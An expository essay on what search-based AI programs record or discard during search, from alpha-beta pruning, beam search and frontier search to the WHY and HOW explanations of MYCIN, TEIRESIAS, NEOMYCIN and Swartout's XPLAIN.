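# How far the intermediate reasoning of search-based AI systems can be inspected

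## What a search program keeps and what it discards

A heuristic search program looks for a solution by generating possibilities step by step, guided by estimates of which ones are promising. Chess computers, route planners, speech recognisers and the medical advice programs of the 1970s all worked this way. So do many current systems in which a language model (a program trained to continue text) tries several lines of reasoning before it answers. Newell and Simon gave search equal standing with symbols in the subtitle of their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry: Symbols and Search*.

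Search is practical because the program does not explore every possibility in full. It drops most of them early, often after only a brief evaluation, and overwrites much of what it does compute. If a doctor, a chess player or a court later asks why the program reached one conclusion and not another, the information needed to answer may have been discarded or never computed.

### States, branches and estimates

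*Heuristic Search as Evidential Reasoning* (Hansson and Mayer, 1989) gives the usual formal description of a search problem. A problem consists of states, which are the situations that can arise, and operators, which turn one state into another. One state is the start and one or more are goals. In the Fifteen Puzzle, for example, a square frame holds fifteen numbered tiles and one gap. Each arrangement of the tiles is a state, each slide of a tile into the gap is an operator, and a solution is a series of slides that ends in the required order. A search tree is a diagram with the start at the top and a line down to every state that one operator can reach, then lines down from each of those states in the same way. A branch is one line of possibilities that follows from a choice made during the search.

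Such trees soon grow too large for any machine to examine whole. In *The Organization of Expert Systems*, Stefik, Aikins and colleagues (1982) gave designers the rule of thumb that a program needing 25 milliseconds per candidate solution can examine about 3.6 million (ten factorial) in a day. They found this limit surprisingly low. Faster hardware has raised it, but not by enough to matter for most problems. An average chess position allows about 35 moves, so two moves by each side produce about 1.5 million possible continuations, and a game lasts much longer than that.

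A chess program stops searching a few moves ahead and scores the positions it finds there, mainly by comparing the pieces on each side. Each score is a heuristic estimate, which means the program guesses how good a position is without playing on to the end. Hansson and Mayer point out that most search programs treat these guesses as if they were true outcomes, because this keeps the rest of the calculation simple.

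Pruning means dropping a branch without examining it fully. Sound pruning provably cannot change the final answer, while heuristic pruning relies on an estimate and may discard the best answer. Chess programmers make much the same distinction between backward and forward pruning, and according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Pruning* page, the forward kind always risks overlooking something. Hansson and Mayer observe, however, that the proofs behind sound pruning treat the estimates as correct, and that when the estimates are uncertain, few of the common techniques can guarantee anything. Sound pruning preserves the answer that the same program would have reached by examining every branch to the same depth. If the estimates at that depth are poor, the answer will be poor with or without pruning.

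### Alpha-beta pruning

The best-known sound method is alpha-beta pruning, which the major chess programs, including IBM's Deep Blue, have used in some form. Marsland's *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (1986) reports that the basic idea appeared in print in 1958 but began earlier, with John McCarthy's group at MIT. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Alpha Beta* page quotes McCarthy's remark that human players prune this way, yet Turing, Shannon and the other early chess programmers did not notice.

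The method builds on minimax, the assumption that each side plays its best. The program chooses the move with the highest score, and the opponent chooses the reply that leaves the program with the lowest. Suppose the program has three moves, A, B and C, and the opponent has three replies to each. The program examines A first. The replies lead to positions worth 5, 7 and 8, and the opponent would pick the 5, so A is worth exactly 5. The program then examines B, where the first reply leads to a position worth 3. The opponent can hold B to 3 or less whatever the other two replies are worth, so B cannot beat A and the program drops it. The first reply to C leads to a position worth 5, so C can at best equal A, and the program drops it too.

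| Move | Replies examined | What the program has established |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 7, 8 | worth exactly 5 |
| B | 3 | worth at most 3 |
| C | 5 | worth at most 5 |

The program's records justify playing A, because they show that A secures 5 and that neither alternative can do better. They don't show how much worse B is, because the program skipped two replies to B. Both might have been harmless, or one might have won the queen. The records also don't show whether C is exactly as good as A or far worse, since the program could choose A without working that out.

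The program looked at five final positions out of nine, and five is the fewest that could have settled the matter. Marsland gives the general formula and credits the proof to Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore. With b moves in every position, a search d moves deep (counting each side's move separately), and the best move always first in line, the number of final positions examined is

b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

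where ⌈ ⌉ rounds up and ⌊ ⌋ rounds down. The small example shows where the terms come from. To prove that the program can get at least 5, it takes one move, A, and all three replies to it. To prove that it cannot get more than 5, it takes all three moves and one good reply to each. The first reply to A serves in both proofs, hence the minus one. For chess, with b = 35 and d = 4, the formula gives 1,225 + 1,225 − 1 = 2,449 positions out of 1,500,625, or about one in six hundred.

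Which facts the program keeps depends on the order in which it examines the moves. If it had started with B, it would have had no earlier score to compare against, so it would have examined all three replies and found B's exact value. It would then have needed to examine three replies to A and one to C. The total would have been seven positions, two more than before, and the program would have recorded the gap between A and B. Programmers work hard to make programs try the best moves first, and each improvement in the ordering leaves less known about the other moves.

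Even the figure of 3 for B depends on how the program is written. Some versions of alpha-beta return only the limit that a branch failed to beat, which here would be "at most 5". Marsland's version uses a refinement called fail-soft, which returns the tightest figure available, so a user could at least learn that B trails A by two points or more. Other refinements produce less information. The minimal-window methods of the late 1970s are based on the idea, as Marsland puts it, that proving a branch inferior takes less computation than finding its exact value. Such a program evaluates the first move properly, then checks only whether each of the others beats the best so far.

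Chess programmers have tried heuristic pruning too. In one scheme, the program considers only the N most promising moves in each position, and N shrinks as the search goes deeper. David Slate and Larry Atkin, who wrote the program CHESS 4.5, thought the main danger was that the program would exclude a key move. Marsland, who quotes them, acknowledges the appeal of a much smaller tree but calls such methods generally unreliable. The program discards a move outside the N best because of its low place in a provisional ranking, without proving any limit on the move's value.

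### Beam search

When a program has to build a single sequence, such as a sentence, it often uses beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best partial sequences at each step and drops the rest. The technique became known through speech recognition. In 1971 a group of scientists proposed a five-year effort to build a system that could understand connected speech, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and errors of meaning below 10%. Harpy, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, met the target in September 1976 with 1,011 words and 5%. According to Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Harpy kept only the best path and those close to it at each decision point, and never returned to the paths it had dropped. An earlier Carnegie Mellon system, Dragon, followed every possible path in parallel, so it was certain to find the best match but was slow. Harpy followed only a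 few of the best paths at a time, according to the abstract of Bruce Lowerre's thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system*, so it was not certain to find the best match.

Suppose a program is building a two-word phrase with a beam of width 2, and has three candidates for the first word.

| First word | Probability | Probability of its best second word | Probability of the whole phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
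| X | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Y | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| Z | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.19 |

After the first word, the program keeps X and Y and drops Z. It extends both and returns the phrase that begins with Y (probability 0.18) rather than the one that begins with X (0.15). It misses the likeliest phrase, which begins with Z. A program that kept only the likeliest word at each step would have done worse, returning the phrase that begins with X. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of methods for producing text from language models, likewise states that beam search finds likelier sequences than this one-word method but does not guarantee finding the likeliest.

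The program passed over Z only because Z ranked third after one word. Its records don't contain the 0.95 because it never computed that number. However, it could have found an upper limit for Z with almost no extra computation. Multiplying by a probability never makes a number larger, so no phrase that begins with Z can exceed 0.2. Since 0.2 is above 0.18, a program that had kept Z's figure could have warned its user that Z might still have won.

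Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used this property to build a sound search for machine translation. Checking every possible translation is infeasible because, with a vocabulary of 32,000 words, the possible translations of twenty words or fewer outnumber the atoms in the observable universe. Their method first runs an ordinary beam search and uses the resulting score as a floor. It then works through the tree one branch at a time, cutting a partial translation only when its score falls below the floor, and raises the floor whenever it finds a better complete translation. In the example above, the floor would be 0.18, so Z, at 0.2, would survive and the search would find the completion that scores 0.19.

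This method is too slow for everyday translation, but it made it possible to measure how often beam search misses the translation that the program's own model scores highest. In a test on 2,169 sentences translated from English into German, beam search with a width of 10 missed that translation for 57.7% of the sentences. A width of 100 took ten times as long and still missed it for 53.6%.

The translations that beam search missed were mostly bad. For 51.8% of the sentences, the model gave its highest score to an empty translation. When Stahlberg and Byrne had the program return the model's highest-scoring translation for every sentence, its score on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, fell from 30.3 to 2.1. Search errors had been hiding this fault in the model. Dropping a branch therefore need not make the translation worse, but it is a serious loss to anyone who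 wants to know why the program produced that translation. A full account would have to mention, for more than half of the sentences, that the model rated something else higher and the search did not reach it, and beam search leaves no sign that this has happened.

Nobody can count such cases without an exact search. *Reproducing and Dissecting Denoising Language Models for Speech Recognition* (2025) reports search errors of 1% or less, but it counts only sentences where the correct transcript scored higher than the program's output. According to a footnote, the remaining errors cannot be counted because the highest possible score is unknown. The tasks and models also differ, so this figure is hard to compare with the 57.7%.

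Beams are usually narrow. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes widths of 2 to 5 as enough for good text, and reports that most systems now use sampling instead for open-ended writing. They draw each next word at random, favoring more likely words. A single sample produces one sequence and leaves no runner-up.

### Erasing to save memory

Pruning saves time. Programs also discard results that they have already paid for, because memory runs out.

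In chess, the same moves played in a different order often lead to the same position, so a program keeps a table of positions it has already searched. Each entry holds a score, the preferred move, the depth of the search behind it, and a flag that marks the score as a true value, an upper bound or a lower bound. This record is close to ideal for reconstructing the program's reasoning, because the depth and flag show how far to trust each score. However, Marsland reports that new entries commonly overwrite old ones in deeper searches, even in tables with room for more than a million. In his own tests, with a table of eight thousand entries, overcrowding could appear in searches only six moves deep.

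Frontier search discards much more. A*, the standard algorithm for finding a shortest route, keeps an Open list of states it has reached but not yet explored and a Closed list of states it has explored. Each state carries a pointer to the one it came from, and when the program reaches the goal, it follows the pointers back to the start to read off the route. Korf, Zhang and colleagues, in *Frontier Search* (2005), calculated that such a search would fill the two gigabytes of memory in a good workstation of the time in just over four minutes. To save memory, their program deletes each state as soon as it has explored it and keeps only the Open list, the frontier. It marks on each remaining state which directions lead back to deleted states so that it does not explore them again.

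When such a program reaches the goal, it has the length of the shortest route but not the route. To recover the route, it records a state about halfway along, searches from the start to that state and from that state to the goal, and splits each half the same way until the pieces are small enough for an ordinary search. These repeated searches at most double the total work when the number of states grows with the square of the distance. A* solved 79 of 100 random Fifteen Puzzles before it ran out of a gigabyte of memory, and the frontier version solved 94 with the same amount.

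Zou, Saleem and Likhachev, in *Attractor-based Closed List Search* (2025), tested frontier search on two-dimensional maps and found it 5.6 times slower than A*, largely because of its repeated searches. Their own program keeps a sparse set of landmark states, about 9% of what A* would store, and fills in the stretches between them by a fixed rule. On the same maps, its faster version took only 1.3 times as long as A*. The program chooses landmarks so that it can still recover the best route found so far to every state on the frontier. It keeps no record of routes that lost to a better one, which is sensible for driving a rover but less so if somebody will later ask about those routes.

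Some search methods keep more. Korf and colleagues also describe a version that writes each deleted state and its parent to disk, so that the route can be recovered by reading the file backward, though this is slow. Kowalski's *And-or Graphs, Theorem-proving Graphs and Bi-directional Search* describes a search for logical proofs that stores every sentence and inference step it generates, and suggests adding pointers from each conclusion back to its premises. Anyone can then follow the pointers to retrace a derivation, as long as there is enough memory to store everything.

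Some of the information a search program discards could help the program as well as its users. Once a conventional search has estimates for the states at its far edge, it makes no use of estimates for the states in between. Hansson and Mayer wrote a program that combined all of these estimates using the rules of probability. On the Eight Puzzle, the three-by-three version of the sliding-tile puzzle, it chose a move towards the goal more than 70% of the time after examining about 175 states. A conventional search needed about six million states to do as well. The comparison somewhat favours their program because they had tuned it on the solutions to every possible Eight Puzzle. When tuned on a much smaller sample of solved puzzles, it still needed only about 750 states.

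### Four kinds of loss

It matters how a piece of reasoning went missing, because the remedies differ.

A chess program short of memory generates moves one at a time, so if the first reply to B is enough to reject B, the program never generates the other two. Even the most thorough log can't contain them, and the only way to learn about them is to run a new search.

The program considered other options but cut them knowing only an upper bound for each, such as 3 for B and 0.2 for Z. The bound on B is low enough to rule it out, but the bound on Z is not. This is the practical difference between sound pruning, which cut B, and heuristic pruning, which cut Z. To learn more about either option, someone has to restart the search at the cut.

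A search program also erases some results it has computed, such as overwritten table entries and the visited states in frontier search. A second run can recover them if the program, its input and any random choices are the same as before. A log kept during the first run would avoid the recomputation but take up storage.

In the last kind of loss, the program keeps everything, but in a form no person can read. Many chess programs keep a history table, which counts for each pair of squares how often a move from one to the other has turned out best or caused a cut. The program uses these counts to guide the rest of the search, and at the end they are all still there, in two grids of 64 by 64 numbers. But nobody can tell from a high count for a knight move which positions the move worked in, or why. Neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers adjusted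 in training, present the same difficulty on a far larger scale. Stahlberg and Byrne could read off the exact score that their model gave to an empty translation, but the reasons for that score were spread through the network's arithmetic, and they had to run further experiments to trace it to a bias towards short outputs. Storing more data would not solve this problem, because someone would still have to work out what the numbers mean.

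### What a user may want to know

People who question a program's answer may want to know how the program reached it, why it did not choose another option, or by how much the chosen option beat the others, and each question requires different records.

Answering the "how" question requires only the path to the result, such as the moves that lead to the 5, the slides that solve the puzzle, or the premises behind the conclusion. Nearly every search program has this path when it finishes or can reconstruct it.

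A why-not question concerns an option that the program did not choose. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a paper on programs that act on explicit beliefs and goals, treats "why did you do X and not F?" as a request for a narrower answer than "why X?", and filters out every reason that does not bear on the contrast. If X and F would both have served a goal, that goal does not explain why the program chose X. Alpha-beta does fairly well by this standard. One opponent reply that holds B to 3 is reason enough to reject B, and the program found such a reply, so it can explain the rejection if it kept that reply. For C, the answer is only that it could not have beaten A, which is less informative. For Z, there is no answer that concerns its merits as a complete phrase.

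The same imbalance appears in Monte Carlo tree search, which spends most of its trial runs on the branches that look best. *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (2024) finds that the search tree is sufficient to explain the recommended plan, but of limited use for explaining alternatives that the program hardly explored. Some programs keep a list of what they dropped. *TreeSeeker* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions by searching for evidence. In one task, the agent tried to identify an actor by searching for features of a role, using words such as "alcoholic" and "drunkard". When these searches led nowhere, it marked two paths as pruned, returned to an earlier point, and began verifying a candidate it already had. A reader can see from the log which paths the agent gave up, but not whether they would eventually have led to the answer.

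Margins take the most computation to provide, because they require an exact value for the rejected move as well as the chosen one. In a four-move chess search, the program must search the three moves below an opening move to find its exact value. By the alpha-beta formula, this takes at least 1,225 + 35 − 1 = 1,259 positions. For all 35 opening moves that comes to 44,065, which is eighteen times the 2,449 needed to pick the best move but only 3% of the full tree. A programmer who wants to win games will not do this extra search, but a hospital might consider it worthwhile.

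### Inspecting, explaining and checking

Inspecting a program's reasoning means looking at the intermediate results as the program used them. Explaining the reasoning means telling a person why the program reached its answer. An explanation is always selective and may be mistaken; it is faithful if it reports what actually determined the answer. Checking an answer means establishing that it is right, which may not require knowing how the program found it.

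A search can easily have one of these three properties without the others. A complete log of 2,449 chess positions is open to inspection but explains very little to a chess player. Anyone can check a solution to the Fifteen Puzzle by sliding the tiles, without understanding the search that found it, but doing so does not show that the solution is the shortest. Frontier search deleted the states that held the evidence for that. In the alpha-beta example, the five positions examined form a certificate, a record that a separate, simpler program can use to check the answer. A few comparisons of their scores confirm that A secures 5 and that nothing beats it.

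Frontier search also shows how an account can pass every check and still not be faithful. The rebuilt route is correct and as short as possible. But where several routes tie for shortest, the later searches may choose different stretches from those the first search followed, so the rebuilt route may not be the one that led the program to the goal. This would matter to an investigator who wanted to know what the program had done, though not to someone who only wants to reach the goal.

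Stefik and colleagues had a similar worry that people working on large engineering designs forget the reasons for a decision and then cannot judge what a change will break. They suggested that a design program should record the justification for each decision and use it to explain the decision later. They also advised that programs for interpreting data should discard a candidate only when there is enough evidence to rule it out. A program that followed both pieces of advice would have a recorded reason for everything it accepted or rejected, but it would reach the limit of 3.6 million candidates a day sooner than one that did not.

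## MYCIN and its answers to WHY and HOW

MYCIN was a Stanford University program of the 1970s that advised doctors on bacterial infections. It worked out which organisms were probably responsible and recommended drugs. It also recorded a reason for almost every step, much as Stefik and colleagues wanted design programs to do. A doctor could consult this record during a session by typing WHY or HOW.

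### Rules, certainty factors and the 0.2 threshold

MYCIN's medical knowledge consisted of rules, about 200 in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. Each rule had a premise, with one or more clauses, and a conclusion. According to one rule, if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and aerobic, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*. Specialists in infectious disease supplied both the rules and the numbers.

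The 0.8 is a certainty factor. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* defines this as a degree of belief between −1 (disproved) and +1 (known to be true), with 0 for no evidence or evenly balanced evidence. Facts about the patient had certainty factors too. MYCIN calculated the certainty of a conclusion by multiplying the certainty of the rule's weakest clause by the rule's own factor. If the stain has a certainty of 1.0, the rod shape 0.8 and the aerobic growth 0.6, the premise gets 0.6 and the conclusion gets 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. When two rules supported the same conclusion with strengths X and Y, MYCIN combined them as X + Y(1 − X), so certainty could increase with more evidence but never exceed 1.

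MYCIN treated a clause as true only if it scored above 0.2. Otherwise, it rejected the rule and ignored the remaining clauses. Shortliffe says that he and his colleagues chose the figure empirically, and *Major Lessons from This Work*, a retrospective by MYCIN's builders, calls it arbitrary. The cut-off was meant to spare the doctor questions about the later clauses of a rule when the first had almost no support. It also kept MYCIN from trying to cover nearly every disease, since sick patients show a little evidence for almost all of them.

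The threshold is a case of heuristic pruning. A rule's strength is limited by its weakest clause, so a rule that MYCIN rejected over a clause at 0.15 could have contributed at most 0.15 to its conclusion. Three such rules for the same conclusion could together have brought it to 0.39, well above the threshold, but MYCIN would have ignored all three. The rule writers knew about the threshold and sometimes set their numbers with it in mind. Two rules for streptococcus at 0.1 each combine to 0.19, which was not enough to put streptococcus on the list of causes to consider further.

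MYCIN kept its weak certainty figures. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, prints a session in which a user asked whether the organism was a streptococcus. MYCIN answered no and listed eight candidates, from *E. coli* at 0.74 down to salmonella at 0.02. Enterobacter, at 0.21, was just strong enough to satisfy a rule that required it, while a type of proteus, at 0.19, was just too weak. The user could see how narrow the difference was. But if MYCIN had skipped a question because of the 0.19, there was no answer to that question for the user to look up.

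### Working backwards from a goal

There are more than three billion ways to choose six organisms from the 120 on MYCIN's list, so the program needed a way to direct its search. It reasoned backwards, starting every consultation from a single goal rule, Rule 092, whose first clause requires an organism that needs treatment. To check that clause, MYCIN looked up the rules that draw conclusions about treatment and found one, Rule 090, that depends on whether the organism is causing significant disease. It then looked up the rules about significance, one of which depends on whether the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body. MYCIN had no rule for working out where a sample came from, so it asked the doctor.

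When MYCIN took up a goal, it tried every relevant rule, even after one had succeeded. It saved work within each rule by skipping the remaining clauses once one failed. Rule 042, for example, tested the site of the sample before two other facts, one of which was how the sample was collected. If the site didn't match, MYCIN skipped the other two facts, along with the rules and questions it would have used to establish them. Rule writers therefore put the most widely used clauses first. The builders later added a preview step, in which MYCIN checked all of a rule's clauses for one already known to be false before starting work on the first.

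This part of the pruning is sound, given the rules and the doctor's answers, because a rule with a definitely false clause cannot produce its conclusion even if its other clauses are true.

### Climbing and descending the history tree

The explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, another account by the project team, Shortliffe added a command, RULE, that displayed the Lisp code of the rule MYCIN was working on. At the weekly meetings, people pointed out that an English version would be useful to doctors. Randall Davis, then a doctoral student, turned RULE into WHY, added HOW, and gave both a history tree to work from.

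Each node in the history tree represented a goal, such as finding the identity of an organism, and showed whether MYCIN pursued it by asking the user, by trying rules, or both. For each rule it tried, MYCIN stored whether the rule had succeeded and, if not, why it had failed, usually as the number of the clause responsible. When a clause in a rule raised a new goal, MYCIN added a node for that goal below the rule.

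In the best-known example, MYCIN was using Rule 003 to identify an organism, and the rule required the organism's category. To find the category, MYCIN tried Rule 037, which led it to ask question 15, whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The doctor typed WHY. MYCIN first restated the question in full, to show how it had interpreted WHY, and then displayed Rule 037 with the established clauses separated from the one still open. The established clauses were that the organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). The open clause was that the patient had not caught the infection in hospital. If that was true, there would be strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae.

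The doctor typed WHY again, and MYCIN moved one level up the tree. It needed the category to identify the organism, and it displayed Rule 003, which compares the organism with the known members of its category and gives 0.9 to each one that matches. The doctor then went down the tree, using HOW to ask what had established that the organism was facultative. MYCIN displayed Rule 027, which had given 0.8 to facultative and 0.2 to anaerobic (unable to grow in oxygen). A last HOW, about the gram stain, reached the bottom of the tree, because the doctor had supplied that fact in answer to question 11.

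These answers took little work to produce, because MYCIN only had to follow links it had already stored. They were also faithful within their limits, since the rule MYCIN displayed was the one it was running, translated piece by piece from the code into English. Swartout, whose own program appears below, notes that if a programmer instead writes an explanation by hand for each part of a program, somebody can later change the program and forget to change the explanation.

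### Why did you rule out streptococcus?

After giving its advice, MYCIN also took typed questions about conclusions it had not reached. When a user asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, MYCIN replied that only Rule 033 could have identified the organism as streptococcus, and offered to explain why the rule hadn't done so. The rule's second clause requires a coccus, a spherical bacterium. MYCIN had already determined that the organism was not a coccus, so it had never tried the rule. When the user asked why the organism was not a coccus, MYCIN answered that the organism was definitely a rod, which excluded every other shape.

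MYCIN had not tried Rule 033, so it had no stored failure for that rule. *Major Lessons from This Work* explains that MYCIN needed extra machinery to say why it had not reached a conclusion. It had to search its rules for those that could have produced the conclusion and work out what had stopped each one. It could look up the stored failure for any rule it had tried, but for the others it compared the clauses with the facts on file and the goals it had pursued. Scott and colleagues give examples of several outcomes.

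| Rule | MYCIN's explanation for not using it |
|---|---|
| 159 | Tried it, but the first clause failed |
| 033 | Never tried it, because a clause was already known to be false |
| 178 | Did not need it, because the answer was already certain |
| 109 | Never pursued the goal that the rule serves |
| 112 | Left it out, because it would have led to circular reasoning |

MYCIN was better able to explain its reasoning than the alpha-beta program, because all its possible lines of reasoning were written in advance as a few hundred rules and it kept its facts until the end of the consultation. It could give a sufficient reason for rejecting a rule it had never begun to evaluate.

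The second clause was enough to block Rule 033, and MYCIN's answer did not show whether the other clauses would have held. A doctor who suspected a laboratory error could use the CHANGE command during the consultation to go back, give a different answer and see where the reasoning led. Getting a full explanation could also take several questions. One user asked whether MYCIN had found out about a blood count. MYCIN replied that it had never needed to, and named Rule 109 as the rule that would have used the result. The user had to look into that rule, ask a second question and look into another rule, 159, before reaching a clause that had failed. That clause required the organism to be a suspected corynebacterium of a particular species, and a third question confirmed that MYCIN had not concluded that it was.

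### Davis on what to record

Davis gives the reasoning behind these features in *Explanation* (1980), a chapter on TEIRESIAS, the program he wrote to explain MYCIN's behaviour and help experts correct its rules. He observes that even experienced programmers find it hard to work out how a large program reached its current state. They often cannot account for what it did earlier, because the values of critical variables are gone. There was also no general method for explaining a program of arbitrary design, so he concluded that designers had to plan for explanation early because nobody could add it to a finished system.

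His own method had four steps. He chose an attempt to use a rule as the smallest event worth explaining. He changed MYCIN to record every such attempt. He then picked the tree of goals as a framework in which a person could make sense of the record, and finally wrote a program to interpret the record in those terms.

All this assumes that replaying what a program did can explain it, which Davis thought true only at the right level of detail. If a chess program justified a move by saying that it "picked the best choice", the player would learn almost nothing, because the choice is what needs explaining. An account of the alpha-beta search and the scoring of positions might help, while an account of data moving between the computer's registers would be accurate but too detailed to be useful. In the small alpha-beta example, a suitable explanation would be that A secures 5 and that one reply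 holds B to 3. The replay must also be complete enough to account for everything the program does.

Some rules are more informative than others. Davis measured the information in a rule as minus the logarithm of its certainty factor, so a rule that merely stated a definition, with a factor of 1, scored zero. Users could then ask for a single explanation that covered several small steps. Davis saw the formula as a way to adjust the level of detail, and admitted that it had no formal justification and took no account of what the user already knew.

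He ranked accuracy above being easy to understand, and wrote of the temptation to dress up the less impressive parts of MYCIN's behaviour. But he had TEIRESIAS leave failed rules out of its answers to HOW during a consultation, on the grounds that they were not normally useful to the average observer. It included them when an expert was looking for a fault.

In Davis's demonstration, MYCIN diagnoses a patient with *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, and the expert objects to the second. TEIRESIAS displays the rule responsible, which applies only if the organism's category is unknown. The expert uses HOW to ask why it is unknown and learns that two rules about the category failed, one of them because the patient had not caught the infection in hospital. Both rules were right to fail, so the expert concludes that MYCIN lacks a rule for patients like this one and begins to write it. The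 test was somewhat artificial, because Davis had created the fault by deleting a rule, but the expert used the recorded failures to find where a rule was missing, which the successful path could not have shown.

Davis acknowledged several limits to the method. It did not cover MYCIN's choice of drugs, much of which happened in complex Lisp code outside the rules. WHY meant only, roughly, "what will you use this for?", so users could not ask why MYCIN had chosen one question rather than another, or why it did so at that point. TEIRESIAS had no description of how MYCIN worked that it could consult. Davis had built his own understanding of MYCIN into the explanation routines, so almost any change to MYCIN's control structure meant rewriting them. He also doubted that replay would suit programs that work mainly with numbers, because he could not think what a program calculating probabilities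 could usefully tell a doctor who interrupted it.

### Rules that remove other rules

Davis also gave MYCIN meta-rules, which are rules about how to use other rules. They could order the rules for a goal or remove some before MYCIN tried any. For instance, Meta-Rule 002 applies to pelvic abscesses and gives moderate support (0.4) for trying rules that mention Enterobacteriaceae before rules that mention gram-positive rods.

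MYCIN would probably have kept no separate record of a rule that a meta-rule removed. Davis had MYCIN record its attempts to use rules, and *Major Lessons from This Work* confirms that it kept no history of rules it had not tried. Pointing to a false clause, the method that worked for streptococcus, might not have helped either, because a removed rule need not contain one. Meta-rules had the same format as medical rules, and the same explanation procedures applied to them, so a user could presumably have displayed the meta-rule and worked out which rules it had removed.

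The problem rarely arose in practice. MYCIN tried all the relevant rules as a precaution, so meta-rules had little to do, and checking for them took time. The builders found only one or two meta-rules that made good medical sense, and they could get the same effect by ordering the medical rules, or the clauses within them, by hand. This saved computation, but it put part of the strategy in an unexplained ordering instead of a rule that users could read.

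### Strategy in the order of the clauses

William Clancey ran into this difficulty when he tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules, using a tutoring program called GUIDON. His *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* gives the example of Rule 535, which links alcoholism to two possible causes of meningitis. The rule has five clauses: the infection is meningitis, the only evidence is circumstantial, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. The first three set the context and make MYCIN settle the broad diagnosis before the details. The fourth keeps it from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. Only the fifth is the evidence that the rule links to the two causes. On the screen, all five look like the same kind of condition.

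MYCIN worked through a rule's clauses in order, so a WHY answer could display the whole rule and still omit part of what had determined the system's behaviour. Davis mentions in a footnote that rule writers sometimes arranged clauses to exploit the way MYCIN worked, and that nothing in the system marked these rules.

Clancey recovered the strategy by listing MYCIN's goals in the order it settled them. MYCIN established that there was an infection, then that it was meningitis, then that it was bacterial, and then looked for particular bacteria. This is a sensible plan that a teacher would want to explain. Other parts of the order were arbitrary. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, so it might ask about alcohol before steroids only because someone had entered the alcohol rule first. A user could not tell from the sequence of questions which parts were deliberate.

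Clancey and a colleague rebuilt the rules as a new system, NEOMYCIN, to make the strategy explicit. Its meta-rules contain no medical knowledge. One directs the program to pursue the unusual causes of a disorder, if there are any. It comes after the meta-rule for common causes, and NEOMYCIN marks that order as significant. A separate classification of diseases shows which causes of bacterial meningitis are unusual. The system therefore contains a record of why it considered one possibility before another.

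To supply those answers, Clancey needed many hours with the original rule writers to find out what their clauses were for. The explanations also became harder to produce. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, translating a rule into English was no longer enough, because a meta-rule about unusual causes does not mention the patient's disease.

Clancey also complained that the rules came without reasons. One rule forbids the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight because the drug settles in growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth, but MYCIN had no record of this reason. Clancey concedes that MYCIN performed well without such knowledge. He found that doctors often could not say why a rule they followed was correct, or produced a reason so slowly and tentatively that they plainly hadn't been using it. No reasoning was hidden here, since the reason for the rule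 played no part in MYCIN's decisions. The missing reason matters in unusual cases. A doctor who knows that the rule protects a child's teeth can decide to break it when the infection might kill the child.

### Reasons that never entered the program

William Swartout found the same gap in an MIT program that advised on digitalis, a heart drug whose helpful dose is close to its poisonous one. When a user asked how it allowed for calcium in the blood, the program printed a translation of its code. If the level was above 10, it set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 and added the condition to a list. The program could not explain what calcium had to do with digitalis. In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) compares this to following a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The programmers had used the medical reasons when they wrote the program, but did not include them because it ran correctly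 without them.

His remedy was to have a second program, XPLAIN, write the advice program and record the reasons for each step as it went. XPLAIN started with a set of medical facts and a set of general principles for giving drugs. One fact was that high calcium, like too much digitalis, makes it more likely that other parts of the heart will take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to a dangerous rhythm. One principle was to check for any condition that leads to the same danger as the drug, and to reduce the dose if the patient has it. XPLAIN searched the facts for such conditions, including high calcium and low potassium, wrote a step for each, and saved the match between fact and principle that had produced the step.

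A doctor who asked why the new program wanted the calcium level got the chain of causes, followed by the decision to reduce the dose. XPLAIN could also hide bookkeeping steps from doctors and show them to programmers. Having to state reasons also exposed a mistake in the old program, which had treated myxedema, a thyroid disease, as making the heart more sensitive to digitalis. This did not fit XPLAIN's principle, so Swartout went back to the medical literature and found that the disease slows the removal of the drug through the kidneys, which requires a different correction.

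Swartout thought it would be difficult to work out the reasons afterwards by analysing the old program, for much the same reason that Davis thought it hard to reconstruct past behaviour. The analyst would need all the medical knowledge that XPLAIN had, and more than one set of reasons might fit the same code.

XPLAIN reproduced only major portions of the digitalis program. Swartout also chose not to address how it might select among different ways of writing a step or back out of failed attempts. XPLAIN could therefore justify each step it had written, but it had no rejected designs to report. A doctor could learn why the program reduced the dose for high calcium, but not what other ways of handling calcium might have been possible.

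### Whether doctors wanted the explanations

MYCIN's builders assumed early on that doctors would not take advice from a program they couldn't question. Formal evidence came almost ten years later, from a survey reported in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*. In it, 200 physicians rated good explanations as the most important requirement for a computer consultant. The survey is good evidence of what doctors said they would insist on, but it doesn't show how often they would have typed WHY while a patient waited.

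Swartout came closer to observing what users wanted explained. In the spring of 1979 he had medical students and fellows run the old digitalis program and ask questions aloud. He answered the questions himself and recorded them on tape. Some people asked how the program calculated a figure, which it could have explained. Others asked why a step made medical sense, such as temporarily reducing the dose for a patient about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. A third group was confused by the program's own questions. One person could not tell whether kidney function that was abnormal but steady counted as "stable". Swartout designed XPLAIN to answer the second kind of question and left the third unsolved. The trials were informal and he gives no counts, so they show that people wanted medical reasons but not how much they wanted them.

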